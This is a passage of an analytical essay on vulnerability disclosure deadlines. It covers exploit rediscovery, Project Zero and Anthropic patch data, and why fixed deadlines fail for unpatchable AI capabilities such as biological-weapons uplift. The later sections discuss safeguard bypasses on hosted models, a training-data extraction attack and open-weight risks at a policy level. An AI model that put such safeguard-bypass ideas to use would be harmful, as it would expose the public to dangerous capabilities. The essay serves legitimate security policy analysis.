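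Ten other reports in six weeks is about one every four days. At that pace, 21 more people could find and report the flaw during a 90-day embargo. Anand asks how many others found it and said nothing. If one finder in ten keeps quiet, eleven reports imply slightly more than one silent finder on average. Anyone who can use the flaw to shop for free has a motive to keep quiet.

This is still only one flaw, and Anand presumably chose it because it was striking. It was probably easy to find, and easy flaws were getting duplicate reports long before language models. In the older Android records, someone else reported about a fifth of the flaws within three months.

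Duplicate discoveries aren't always independent, either. In May 2026, a group called V12 published an exploit for a variant of Dirty Frag. Solar Designer wrote in *Dirty Frag variants* (2026), a thread on Openwall's public oss-security list, that he suspected the group had worked from someone else's public post. He asked them about it on Twitter and got no answer.

Anthropic and Project Zero see many more flaws than any one researcher, and both report that the risk is rising. Anthropic says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it sees more rediscovery as models improve. Silvanovich of Project Zero writes that a flaw reported now puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago. λ has very probably risen, but nobody has published a figure that could replace the old estimates.

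### Before the patch and after it

In his other experiment, Anand compared the code of React, a widely used tool for building websites, before and after several security patches. With the help of a language model, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Skilled people used to need days for this. His exploit could only make a site unavailable, which is usually easier than taking it over, so half an hour isn't a fair estimate for every flaw.

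Duplicate reports and fast exploits affect different parts of an embargo, though people who want shorter embargoes often cite them together as if they were one problem.

| | Rediscovery | Patch analysis |
|---|---|---|
| When secrecy fails | Before the patch | After the fix becomes public |
| What an attacker has to do | Find the flaw unaided | Read the fix |
| Evidence from 2026 | Eleven reports of one flaw in six weeks | An exploit in 30 minutes for React, and within two days for Dirty Frag |
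| What protects users | A faster patch, or a mitigation | Faster installation, or a mitigation |

In the invented case, the vendor needed 62 days to release its patch, and Ines kept the details secret for another 28. If attackers rediscover half of all flaws each month, the flaw stays unknown to them for an average of 33 of the 62 days. At the RAND study's rate of 5.7% a year, it stays unknown to them for nearly all 62. But if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch in half an hour, keeping the details secret for the last 28 days hides almost nothing from them, whatever the rate of rediscovery.

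Rediscovery therefore makes secrecy less reliable while the vendor is working on a fix, and a shorter deadline helps if it gets the vendor to finish sooner. Once the fix is out, secrecy is pointless because attackers can find the flaw by analyzing the patch. A shorter deadline doesn't prevent this, and users are exposed until they install the patch, however quickly the vendor wrote it.

The second problem is worse for the Linux kernel, because attackers can read a public fix while most users are still waiting for their distributor to ship it. Users affected by Dirty Frag were in that position when the exploit appeared.

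### The April 2026 debate

On 28 April, the day before Theori published Copy Fail, Jeremy Stanley asked on oss-security whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. He handles security reports for several large open-source projects and described a "seemingly unending deluge" of them. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

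Jacob Bachmeyer agreed. He argued that people who ask a model similar questions will get similar answers, so everyone should treat these flaws as already public. The maintainer Willy Tarreau was already moving that way. In the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) says he now removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, then merges the fix and releases a new version. He thinks embargoes have begun to work against security, since users stay exposed until someone acts. In his view, a small model is enough for a determined attacker, who can run it several times and guide it.

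Greg Dahlman replied that the cost of finding a flaw matters because it affects who else can find it. Attackers can easily repeat a search that someone might have run with a small free model on a home computer, but few can afford one on which Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars. Dahlman (2026) also doubted that abandoning embargoes would reduce the work, since the same people would still have to write the fixes and each public report would interrupt them as an emergency.

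Stanley (2026) also worried that AI companies might train their models on what users type. If a maintainer asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw, a later model could then reveal it to attackers. Colleagues told him that some business contracts forbid such training, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. He doubted that every company would honor its contracts or stay that slow. Still, six months is much longer than the 90 days his projects allow, so this risk is a poor reason to shorten a deadline.

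Dahlman's distinction seems the most useful point in the debate. "Found by AI" covers everything from a flaw that a free model reports on the first attempt to one that took an expert's idea and a large budget. A maintainer can't always tell how hard a flaw was to find, but a second report of it is strong evidence that a third person can find it too. Shortening an embargo when duplicate reports arrive would be more sensible than setting its length at the start based on the tool used to find the flaw.

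A weakness in Tarreau's approach became visible nine days after the debate started, when leaving details out of the public description didn't hide what Dirty Frag's fix was for. The approach works best when the release follows almost immediately and users install it quickly. It is much riskier for the kernel, where a fix has to pass through many distributors.

Openwall's records also provide evidence that embargoes can still work, since most lasted about as long as their participants had planned. At least five of the 139 in 2026, or about 4%, ended early, including Dirty Frag's. Another kernel flaw reached the list late on 14 May and was public within three and a half hours, although disclosure had been planned for 20 May. Openwall doesn't give the cause. The records don't show how many attackers already knew of a flaw.

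### Who has to do the work

The strongest objections to shorter deadlines come from the people who have to meet them. Openwall recorded 91 reports to its private lists from January to July 2026, up from 44 in the same months of 2025. Some of these reports are worthless, including one that was described as "AI slop" in the subject line when it was made public. Its sender had asked for a 90-day embargo, and it was held for almost 58 days, the longest embargo of 2026.

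Stanley says his projects try to manage so many reports in private that they make more mistakes, and some flaws leak before distributors have had enough warning. Making reports public immediately would let more people help with the fixes. A shorter deadline wouldn't, but it would leave fewer secrets to manage at once, as Solar Designer argued in 2012.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden of its own reports by including a patch or mitigation where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends one project a large number of reports. The new deadlines don't apply to findings from its models that no person has reviewed. These limits are sensible, but they cover only Anthropic's reports, and maintainers also have to handle reports from everyone else.

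Project Zero adopted a gradual schedule in response to vendors who feared that a very short deadline would distort their priorities or make some of them give up. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some benefit in the short term, and describes the schedule as "challenging but realistic". She hopes it will lead vendors to rebuild their processes so they can fix every reported flaw quickly.

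The schedule is a reasonable answer to the fear that vendors will give up, because a company that can't manage 30 days today may manage 60 next year. It does less to stop vendors from putting Project Zero's reports ahead of others, since each cut gives them a stronger reason to do so. If rediscovery is already as common as Silvanovich believes, the longer deadlines also expose users to extra risk until January 2028, and users benefit from the wait only if vendors use the time to get faster.

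## Do deadlines make vendors patch faster

Shorter embargoes will help users only if they make vendors patch faster. The evidence on this is mostly Project Zero's own counts, and none of it comes from an experiment in which some vendors received a deadline and others didn't.

### Project Zero's record

Project Zero reported a 95.5% success rate in July 2025, having published 95 of 2,131 flaws unpatched. For the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, the rate is 96.9%, but that counts 238 patches released in the grace period after the 90-day deadline as on time. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these flaws, or 84.5%, within the 90 days.

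AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* gives the same counts as they stood in mid-2019, so subtraction shows how the record changed.

| Period | Flaws | Patched within 90 days | Patched in the grace period | Published unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to February 2015 | 204 | 83% | No grace period | 17% |
| February 2015 to mid-2019 | 1,434 | 85% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Mid-2019 to July 2025 | 493 | 82% | 13% | 4.9% |

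The share of Project Zero's reported vulnerabilities that vendors patched within 90 days hardly changed in eleven years. Most of the apparent improvement in 2015 came from counting patches released up to two weeks after the deadline as on time. The share published without a patch roughly doubled after mid-2019, but Project Zero also changed which products it studied, so this doesn't prove that vendors got slower.

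The deadline may have had its whole effect at the start, with vendors keeping to it since, or vendors might have taken about this long anyway. To tell which, we would need to know how long they took without a deadline. Google's researchers remember many patches taking over six months, and Willis says the same of some flaws in 2014, but neither account gives the distribution of patch times. If one patch in six took that long and the rest took two months, people would still remember "many" slow ones, but the deadline would have changed less than their memories suggest.

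Project Zero also gives two before-and-after comparisons. One vendor's responses to reports on the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Using the same product is a good precaution, because flaws in a different product might be easier to fix. However, Project Zero picked these two vendors from dozens and doesn't name them. Seven years is also long enough for a company to rebuild its release process for reasons unrelated to deadlines.

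Fix times fell from 2019 to 2021, although the deadline stayed at 90 days. Schoen (2022), also writing for Project Zero, reported that vendors took 61 days on average to fix flaws from those years. Techzine's *Software vendors fix security bugs in 52 days on average* gives the yearly averages as 67, 54 and 52 days. The largest vendors changed little. According to TechRadar's *Google has some surprisingly good news about the state of online security*, Apple's time fell from 71 days to 64 and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, while Google's rose from 49 to 53. The remaining vendors together cut their time by more than half, but that group may have had different members each year.

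Schoen suspected that vendors had learned good practices from one another. According to PortSwigger, Schoen also warned that the flaws Project Zero finds may be outliers, because vendors trust the team's reports to be accurate and know that it will publish. A student who set the same deadline might get a slower response.

Comparing reports that carry a deadline with reports the same vendors received without one can overstate the deadline's effect, because vendors may move engineers from the second group to the first. Suppose a vendor normally fixes every flaw in 80 days, then moves engineers to Project Zero's reports, which carry a deadline. Those reports now take 60 days, while all the others take 90. The comparison would show a 30-day benefit, although Project Zero's flaws are fixed only 20 days sooner and the others are fixed 10 days later. If the vendor has more than twice as many of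 the others, its average fix has become slower. Project Zero admits that some vendors favour its reports, but nobody has published figures on the reports they neglect.

### Fix times in 2025 and 2026

Project Zero has published the report and fix dates for flaws reported since June 2025. Vendors appear to have become much faster at fixing them. The median fix took 75 days in the 2025 table, which lists 37 fixed flaws, and 42 days in the 2026 table, which lists 57 up to 3 November.

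Most of that improvement appears only because the median leaves out reports that were still open and not yet due. The 2026 table has 44 of these, all sent since late August, so the median includes the quick fixes from those months but not the slow ones. A fairer comparison uses only reports that had reached day 90, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. The median is just over 70 days for the 46 such reports from 2026, compared with just over 76 for the 38 from 2025.

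The table below follows both groups and gives the share of the remaining flaws that vendors fixed in each period.

| Days since the report | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3 of 38 (8%) | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| 31–60 | 7 of 35 (20%) | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| 61–90 | 14 of 28 (50%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 91–104 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |

One of the 2025 fixes in the last row may belong in the row above, because Project Zero lists it as taking 98 days but gives dates 90 days apart.

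In both years, a flaw still unpatched after 30 days had about a one-in-five chance of being fixed in the next 30. For a flaw still unpatched after 60 days, the chance over the following 30 was at least even. We would expect this increase if vendors plan their work around the deadline. It is the best sign in Project Zero's data that the deadline matters, but it isn't proof, because difficult patches may simply take about 80 days to write and test. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of flaws, because vendors release fixes in batches. Microsoft, for example, fixed seven of the 2025 flaws on a single day.

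A deadline can also slow a vendor down. The 90+30 rule gave vendors little reason to finish early, so some of the patches from days 61 to 90 may have been ready sooner.

The move to Full 60 in February 2027 will be a much better test. If the cluster of fixes moves from around day 80 to around day 55, the deadline was probably causing it. If the cluster doesn't move, Project Zero will publish many unpatched flaws. At 2026 patching speeds, 25 of the 46 flaws would have had no patch on day 60, and 31 would have had none on day 30.

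Individual vendors' patch times changed a lot between 2025 and 2026, even though the limit stayed at 90 days. Microsoft fixed twelve Windows flaws from 2025 in a median of 93.5 days, then fixed two from 2026 in 8 and 19 days. Samsung's mobile division slowed from a median of 54 days to about 76. Part of the rise in very quick fixes comes from a change in who received the reports. The Linux kernel and FreeType, an open-source font library, account for 8 of the 15 flaws fixed within 30 days in 2026, and neither appears in the 2025 table.

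Google, Project Zero's own employer, is the slowest vendor in these tables. Ten of the 46 flaws were in Google products, and Google fixed four of them within 90 days. Other vendors fixed 33 of the remaining 36 in that time. Two flaws in Pixel phones, reported on 17 March, were still unfixed on 3 November, after 231 days. Ten reports are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tables don't include reasons for the delays. Still, Project Zero says it treats Google like any other vendor, so a deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a quick patch even from a company with ample money and engineers.

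### Studies of disclosure and patching

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws, to estimate how disclosure affects patching across many vendors. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the 137% applies to the chance of a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise a 1% daily chance to 2.37% and cut the average time to patch from 100 days to 42. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

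The effect is large, but the published flaws were not chosen at random. People may publish one kind of flaw immediately and report another kind privately, and vendors may treat the two kinds differently regardless of how they are disclosed. The team released its data, so others could check how much the result depends on these differences.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses records from 2001 to 2003 and concludes that private reporting makes patches take about 35% longer, after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor. In the raw data, vendors patched flaws known only to them sooner than public ones. The blog attributes this to the fact that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

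That conclusion seems to have the sign backwards. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a quicker patch. The coefficient for open-source vendors is positive, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that they patched faster. The average coefficient for private reporting is also positive, so vendors apparently patched secret flaws at a rate about 35% higher than public ones. But this difference reversed over time. For a flaw of typical severity, the blog's figures imply that vendors patched secret flaws nearly three times as fast as public ones in 2001, but about 30% more slowly in 2003.

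The blog's model is rough and explains little of the variation, so the study by Arora and colleagues deserves more weight. But the estimated effect changes direction with the year and the choice of model, so the evidence for any particular number, including 137%, is weak.

The study also measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline works mainly by threatening publication. If publication makes vendors hurry, they presumably dislike it enough for the threat to work too. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline may partly explain the difference, but the researchers suggest instead that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that its analysis was valuable. Their data can't separate these explanations.

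Other research has measured how publishing a flaw affects attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had published in full with attacks on flaws that they had disclosed in a limited way. The data came from 2.4 billion intrusion-detection alerts at 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary for LSE Business Review. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

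Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because publication also made defenders act faster. If so, full disclosure mostly made the harm happen earlier. That makes a better case for deadlines than the pessimistic versions of the model, in which publication multiplies attacks many times over. But attacks on a flaw that nobody has described are hard to detect, so the alerts probably missed some of them. The firms also had intrusion detection systems, which most home users don't have.

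The study also found that full disclosure had a greater effect on attacks when people were reporting many flaws at once, possibly because attackers take advantage of periods when defenders are busy. This is a concern in 2026 because AI models have made such periods much more common.

### Anthropic's backlog

In a year, Anthropic has reported more flaws, mostly to open-source projects, than Project Zero did in a decade. Its published totals show how a 90-day limit worked at that volume.

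| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The November share is low partly because many reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch after at least 164 days. The true number is probably higher, since some patches must be for later reports.

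Some of these reports don't describe real flaws. Security firms had confirmed 1,862 of the 5,087, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside check. Even if every known patch fixed a confirmed flaw, maintainers would have patched only about a third of the confirmed flaws. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory.

In May, the average patch for a serious flaw took two weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Like the 42-day median in Project Zero's 2026 table, that average is misleading because it leaves out unpatched flaws. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic explained, reasonably at the time, that most reports were still early in their 90 days and that it expected many more patches soon. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded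 system.

Outsiders have found the record hard to check. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches weird and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has since added many entries to its public ledger, which gives a digital fingerprint of each finding. Once Anthropic publishes a flaw, anyone can confirm that the description matches the fingerprint, but until then they have to trust Anthropic that the flaw is real.

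Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who received five reports about his program curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. The outside firms confirm over 90% of the findings they check, so curl may be atypical, but maintainers have to investigate the bad reports as well as the good ones.

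Anthropic's deadline didn't force vendors to patch, because Anthropic didn't enforce it. When Anthropic granted its 30-day extension on 16 November, it didn't say how many serious flaws were overdue. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already remained unpatched past a deadline three times as long as the new one. A serious flaw reported on 22 May will have been secret for almost seven months by the time the extension ends.

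Nobody can tell from this record how maintainers would have responded to a deadline they believed in. If Anthropic publishes the overdue flaws together, it will provide better evidence, but many people would suddenly have to deal with many public flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure helped attackers most in that situation.

### When maintainers have no time

Unwillingness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the backlog. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 71% of Anthropic's reports and patched 12%. Acknowledging a report takes much less effort than fixing a flaw, so the first figure doesn't show that every maintainer was eager to help. But several had told Anthropic by May that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

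Suppose a volunteer project receives ten flaws a month and can fix four. If the volunteers always choose flaws they can still finish in time, they will meet a 90-day deadline for four in ten, and the finders will publish the other six unpatched. With a 30-day deadline, the volunteers would still fix four in ten, but the other six would become public two months earlier.

In the model, μ depends on T only if the vendor can respond. A company that has put off fixing a flaw because other work was more profitable can prioritize it when a deadline threatens its reputation. The volunteers can also prioritize a flaw, but only by delaying the fix for another. If the person who reported the other flaw set no deadline, users may end up worse off, even though the finder who did set one has an excellent record of getting flaws patched.

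When Anthropic's teams approach maintainers, they consider both the severity of a finding and how many reports the maintainer already has, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. This eases the load on maintainers but keeps flaws secret for longer, and no deadline limits the delay because the disclosure period starts only when Anthropic sends the report. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, but others are real flaws that the maintainer doesn't know about.

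In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate vulnerabilities at its current pace. Other people with similar tools would find many of the same flaws in that time, and some already have. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Vendors can patch faster when they have more help, which a deadline doesn't provide. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code, while most open-source fixes depend on volunteers. These companies found the flaws themselves, so no outside finder was threatening to publish them. Anthropic now offers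 open-source maintainers free scans, suggested patches, and six months of its Claude Ultra service. Such help could raise μ directly, though someone still has to review and test each patch.

Even a company with plenty of engineers can fall behind. Project Zero sent Apple 22 reports about its image-handling software over four days in August 2026, and Apple had fixed eight of them by early November. Apple wasn't late, because the first deadlines for the other 14 were almost three weeks away. But if finders keep sending reports at that rate, large vendors will increasingly have the same problem as volunteers.

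Deadlines probably do speed up patches from vendors that can fix a flaw but have been slow to do so. The rush of fixes before day 90 and Google's experience of waiting for vendors without a deadline both support this, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many days a deadline saves. When maintainers are already working through reports as fast as they can, a finder can help more by sending a tested patch than by setting an earlier deadline.

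## Why a deadline fails for a dangerous capability that cannot be patched

A finder can't send a tested patch when the danger lies in what an AI model can do. Suppose Ines later tests a new model and finds that it gives someone with ordinary scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. Giving the developer a 90-day deadline, as she did with the document viewer, wouldn't make anyone safer.

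*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a way to report such findings to the US government, works through an invented case much like this one. Researchers test an AI tool for biological design before its release and find that it could speed up weapons work. Some of the responses restrict who may use the tool and others strengthen defenses elsewhere, but none of them patches it. Companies that make DNA to order improve how they screen orders, and scientists work on vaccines.

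### What a deadline takes for granted

Ines's deadline for the document viewer rested on four assumptions: that someone could fix the flaw, that 90 days was long enough, that the threat of publication would make the vendor hurry, and that the details would lose most of their danger once users had the patch. These assumptions held reasonably well. The vendor finished the patch on day 62, and two thirds of users had installed it by the time she published.

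It is much less clear that anyone can fix the biological finding than the mistake in the viewer, because a model that answers a biology question correctly hasn't made a mistake. The knowledge that makes the model dangerous may also make it useful. In the invented case, government scientists can use the same design tool to develop vaccines. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, even when the model is plainly doing something wrong. For example, researchers have studied for over a decade how small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, but have made little progress in preventing it. A developer could train a new model without the dangerous knowledge, but that is closer to replacing the product than to repairing it.

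The developer also cannot control how long a remedy takes. The developer may be able to add a filter within days, but a filter only blocks the use of the capability. Measures that would make the capability less dangerous, such as vaccines and better DNA screening, depend on many organisations, and a vaccine takes much longer than 90 days to develop, test and give to people. Sinha and colleagues suggest that flaws nobody can patch may need longer disclosure timelines. A longer timeline helps when a remedy is being developed slowly, but if no remedy is coming, a 365-day limit will expire without one, just as a 90-day limit would.

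The threat of publication works on a vendor that can write a patch and would be embarrassed not to. An AI developer may fear embarrassment just as much, but it can't develop a vaccine. Health agencies and DNA manufacturers can do something useful, but they have no missed deadline to be embarrassed about. The threat is also hard to believe. A finder may publish an unpatched software flaw to keep her deadlines credible, but the developer knows that this wouldn't justify publishing help with a biological weapon.

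Finally, fixing the model doesn't make the published details harmless. Ines's demonstration file does nothing to people's computers once they have updated the document viewer. But if she published the model's answers about weapons, anyone who had saved them could still use them, even if the developer blocked the question the next morning.

Definitions in this field often assume a fix. *Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, defines the purpose of an embargo as allowing time to develop, test and distribute patches or fixes. Ines's second finding wouldn't qualify for an embargo under that definition, though it needs secrecy more than the viewer's flaw did.

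### The model with the patch rate at zero

If nobody can remove a capability, the patch rate μ is zero whether the deadline T is 7 days or 700. The 90-day limit looked good in the earlier estimate because it shortened the average wait for a patch, but no deadline can do that when a patch is impossible.

Let q be the chance that someone hostile can already use the capability. The average daily harm is q × h_s if Ines stays silent and h_p if she publishes, so she should publish only if h_p is less than q × h_s.

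For the biological finding, h_p is probably the larger of the two harms, even if an attacker is certain to have the capability. Users of the document viewer could switch off embedded fonts after a warning. People can't do anything comparable about a disease that doesn't exist yet, so publication could reduce the harm only by making attacks rarer.

Ines can reach most of the people who could act on a warning without publishing. The developer, the health agencies and the companies that make DNA are few enough for her or a coordinator to contact directly, whereas she had no private way to warn the viewer's ten million users. Publication would inform the attackers but few additional defenders.

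The comparison can have three results:

- If h_p is at least as large as h_s, Ines should never publish, because q can't be greater than 1.
- If attackers are already using the capability and a public warning would help their targets more than it helped other attackers, she should publish now.
- In the remaining cases she should wait until something outside the calculation changes q or h_p, such as the release of a similar model or the arrival of a vaccine.

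These results don't depend on μ being exactly zero. Suppose countermeasures will end the hazard after ten years on average, whatever deadline Ines sets, and that attackers acquire 20% of such capabilities each year. The table compares this case with the earlier estimate for a software vendor that responds to deadlines, which uses the same 20% rate.

| | Software vendor that responds | Capability with a ten-year remedy |
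|---|---|---|
| Secret days if the finder waits | 17.8 | 2,520 |
| Secret days with a 90-day deadline | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Public days with a 90-day deadline | 1.3 | 3,561 |
| The deadline pays if h_p is below | 13 × h_s | 0.7 × h_s |

A deadline was worthwhile for the software flaw even if each day after publication was many times as harmful as a day of secret attacks. For the capability, the 90-day deadline reduces the number of days of secret attacks but adds almost ten years of public ones, so it is worthwhile only if a day after publication is less harmful than a day of secret attacks.

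The model produces a date only if h_p is smaller than h_s and no attacker has the capability yet. Silence is then better at first but gets worse as q rises, and Ines should publish when q reaches h_p ÷ h_s. Under the model's constant rate of rediscovery, that happens on day −ln(1 − h_p/h_s)/λ.

If h_p is half of h_s, the right day comes after almost twelve years at the RAND study's rate of 5.7% a year, after about three years at 20% a year, and after 30 days at 50% a month. Those rates are for software flaws, and nobody has measured one for AI capabilities. In the invented biological case, many more groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, which would make q rise quickly, but that is a guess.

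A date calculated this way is an estimate of when attackers will have caught up. It puts no pressure on anyone, and Ines would do better to watch for signs that attackers have caught up than to trust the estimate. If a rival released an equally capable model on day 20, she would have no reason to wait until day 1,134.

### Three findings that look alike

A software flaw is dangerous once an attacker knows about it, because millions of people already have the faulty program. To misuse an AI capability, an attacker must both know about it and have access to a model that has it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders have time to respond as long as attackers lack at least one of these. Publication gives attackers only the knowledge, so its effect depends a great deal on who can use the model.

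Three reports could all be titled "model helps with biological weapons" and still need different treatment. The first describes a way around a single safeguard on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. The second describes a capability that the safeguards still block. The third concerns a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

| | Bypass of one safeguard on a hosted model | Capability behind working safeguards | Capability in a model with public weights |
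|---|---|---|---|
| What stands in an attacker's way | Not knowing the bypass | Lack of access | Not knowing of the capability, or how to bring it out |
| What the developer can do | Block the bypass for every user at once | Maintain the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model | Stop offering the download, but not recall copies |
| Patch rate μ | High, and a deadline can raise it | Zero for the capability itself | Zero |
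| Effect of publishing the method | Small, after the developer has blocked it | Small while the safeguards hold, serious if they fail | Immediate, for everyone with a copy |
| Does a deadline suit it? | Yes | No, though one can apply to any gap in the safeguards | No |

A deadline suits the bypass even better than it suited the document viewer. When the developer updates a filter on its own servers, every user gets the new version at the same time, so there is no patch gap. Ines can check the repair by trying the bypass again. A deadline much shorter than 90 days might be reasonable, since no phone maker or mobile carrier has to approve the change.

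Researchers have already used an ordinary deadline for a problem in a hosted model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a Google paper on an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The researchers who found the attack told OpenAI privately, waited 90 days and then published.

A developer who can block one bypass can't necessarily block them all. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working example of it as a separate vulnerability. This distinction helps decide where a deadline belongs. A deadline suits a particular request that gets past the filter, since a developer can fix that in an afternoon, but no developer will meet a deadline for stopping people from talking the model out of its refusals in general.

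The bypass may also work on other companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that some flaws affect many AI systems at once and that companies rarely pass reports on to their competitors. If Ines told only one developer and published once it had blocked the bypass, she would expose the other companies' users. Any affected model with public weights would stay exposed, because its developer can't update the copies people have downloaded.

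Suppose the safeguards work. Ines found the capability because the developer gave her a version of the model without them. An attacker who read her report would learn that the model was worth attacking, but would still have to get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Keeping the report secret mainly avoids drawing attackers to the model, so it protects the public less than the safeguards do. Secrecy becomes much more important as soon as someone finds a bypass.

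On a hosted model, a bypass that makes the model tell rude jokes and one that unlocks help with weapons can be equally easy to block, and a deadline can hurry the developer in both cases. If the developer misses the deadline, a researcher can publish the joke bypass as promised. But publishing the weapons bypass would give everyone the capability, so she should still withhold the working method.

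Sinha and colleagues note that attackers have full access to models with public weights and that developers can't mitigate a vulnerability in them after release. Secrecy is then the only barrier, and it may be a weak one, since anyone who has the model and wants a biological weapon can simply ask it. The method for bringing out the capability may stay secret longer. In the invented case, the researchers had to train the tool further and add software around it before they found the danger. Publishing that method would do the most harm when no developer can repair the model.

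### What proposals for AI flaws say about time

Researchers have been trying to fit AI into vulnerability disclosure for several years. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) applied CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability to machine learning and warned that some of the questions this raised might need a new paradigm. Cattell and colleagues then proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a process made for AI, and later proposals build on it.

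They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The developer states both in a model card, a public description of what the model is for and where its limits are. A person who finds a flaw submits examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer checks whether the examples are sound and whether they contradict the card. If it rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can see confidential data that the developer won't show the finder.

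The proposed process has no deadline, and the 90 days appear only in the ChatGPT example. A developer may use the scope section of its card to exclude known problems that it does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within the next year, including fundamental flaws that nobody can correct. This rule lets the developer say in advance that it won't answer for such problems, whereas a deadline would force a slow vendor to answer for a flaw on a certain date.

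A dangerous capability would fit that exclusion well. The developer could write that its model may assist weapons work, that it cannot remove the knowledge, and that reports about it are out of scope. The panel can still recommend publishing an out-of-scope problem because of its potential impact. But that option is meant for uses that have become common, and very few people use a model to build weapons.

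Sidhpurwala and colleagues adapt this proposal and add a neutral committee that would give each confirmed safety hazard a tracking number, as the CVE system does for software flaws. They set no time limit either. Their version of the exclusion drops the one-year period, so a developer can exclude any known problem that it can't fix or doesn't intend to.

They do suggest a more useful way to describe an unfixed hazard. A developer could publish whether a product is affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation, and give a reason such as working guardrails. A hosted model could then be "unaffected" this month and "affected" after someone breaks the guardrails. They also observe that a safety hazard can emerge years after a model's release, as the world around it changes. That makes it harder to say when a deadline should start running. If Ines's model became dangerous only because a new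 laboratory service made its advice easier to follow, the day of her report would be an arbitrary starting point.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting problems, after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The tool sets no time limit of its own, but reporters state on the form whether, when and where they plan to publish. In a sample report in the paper, the timeline is "Short-term (1-30 days)". Organisations that receive reports told the researchers that this information is critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google's reward programme requested it on their forms. The researchers leave the choice of a period to others, and ask policymakers to consider how disclosure timelines balance incentives for research against the prevention of harm.

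FLARE-AI lets a reporter send a single report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, which is very helpful when a bypass works on many models. This could be a problem for Ines, because each recipient of a report on a dangerous capability is another possible leak. In the earlier example, thirty organisations had a 26% chance of at least one leak during a single embargo. Without a patch to end the embargo, the organisations have to keep the secret for as long as it matters. If they face the same risk every 90 days, the chance of a leak within a year is about 70%.

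FLARE-AI makes an exception for evidence that is itself a hazard. It refuses reports that involve images of child sexual abuse and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. A transcript that helps with a biological weapon deserves similar handling.

### What AI companies accept

The companies' own policies cover capabilities even less. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

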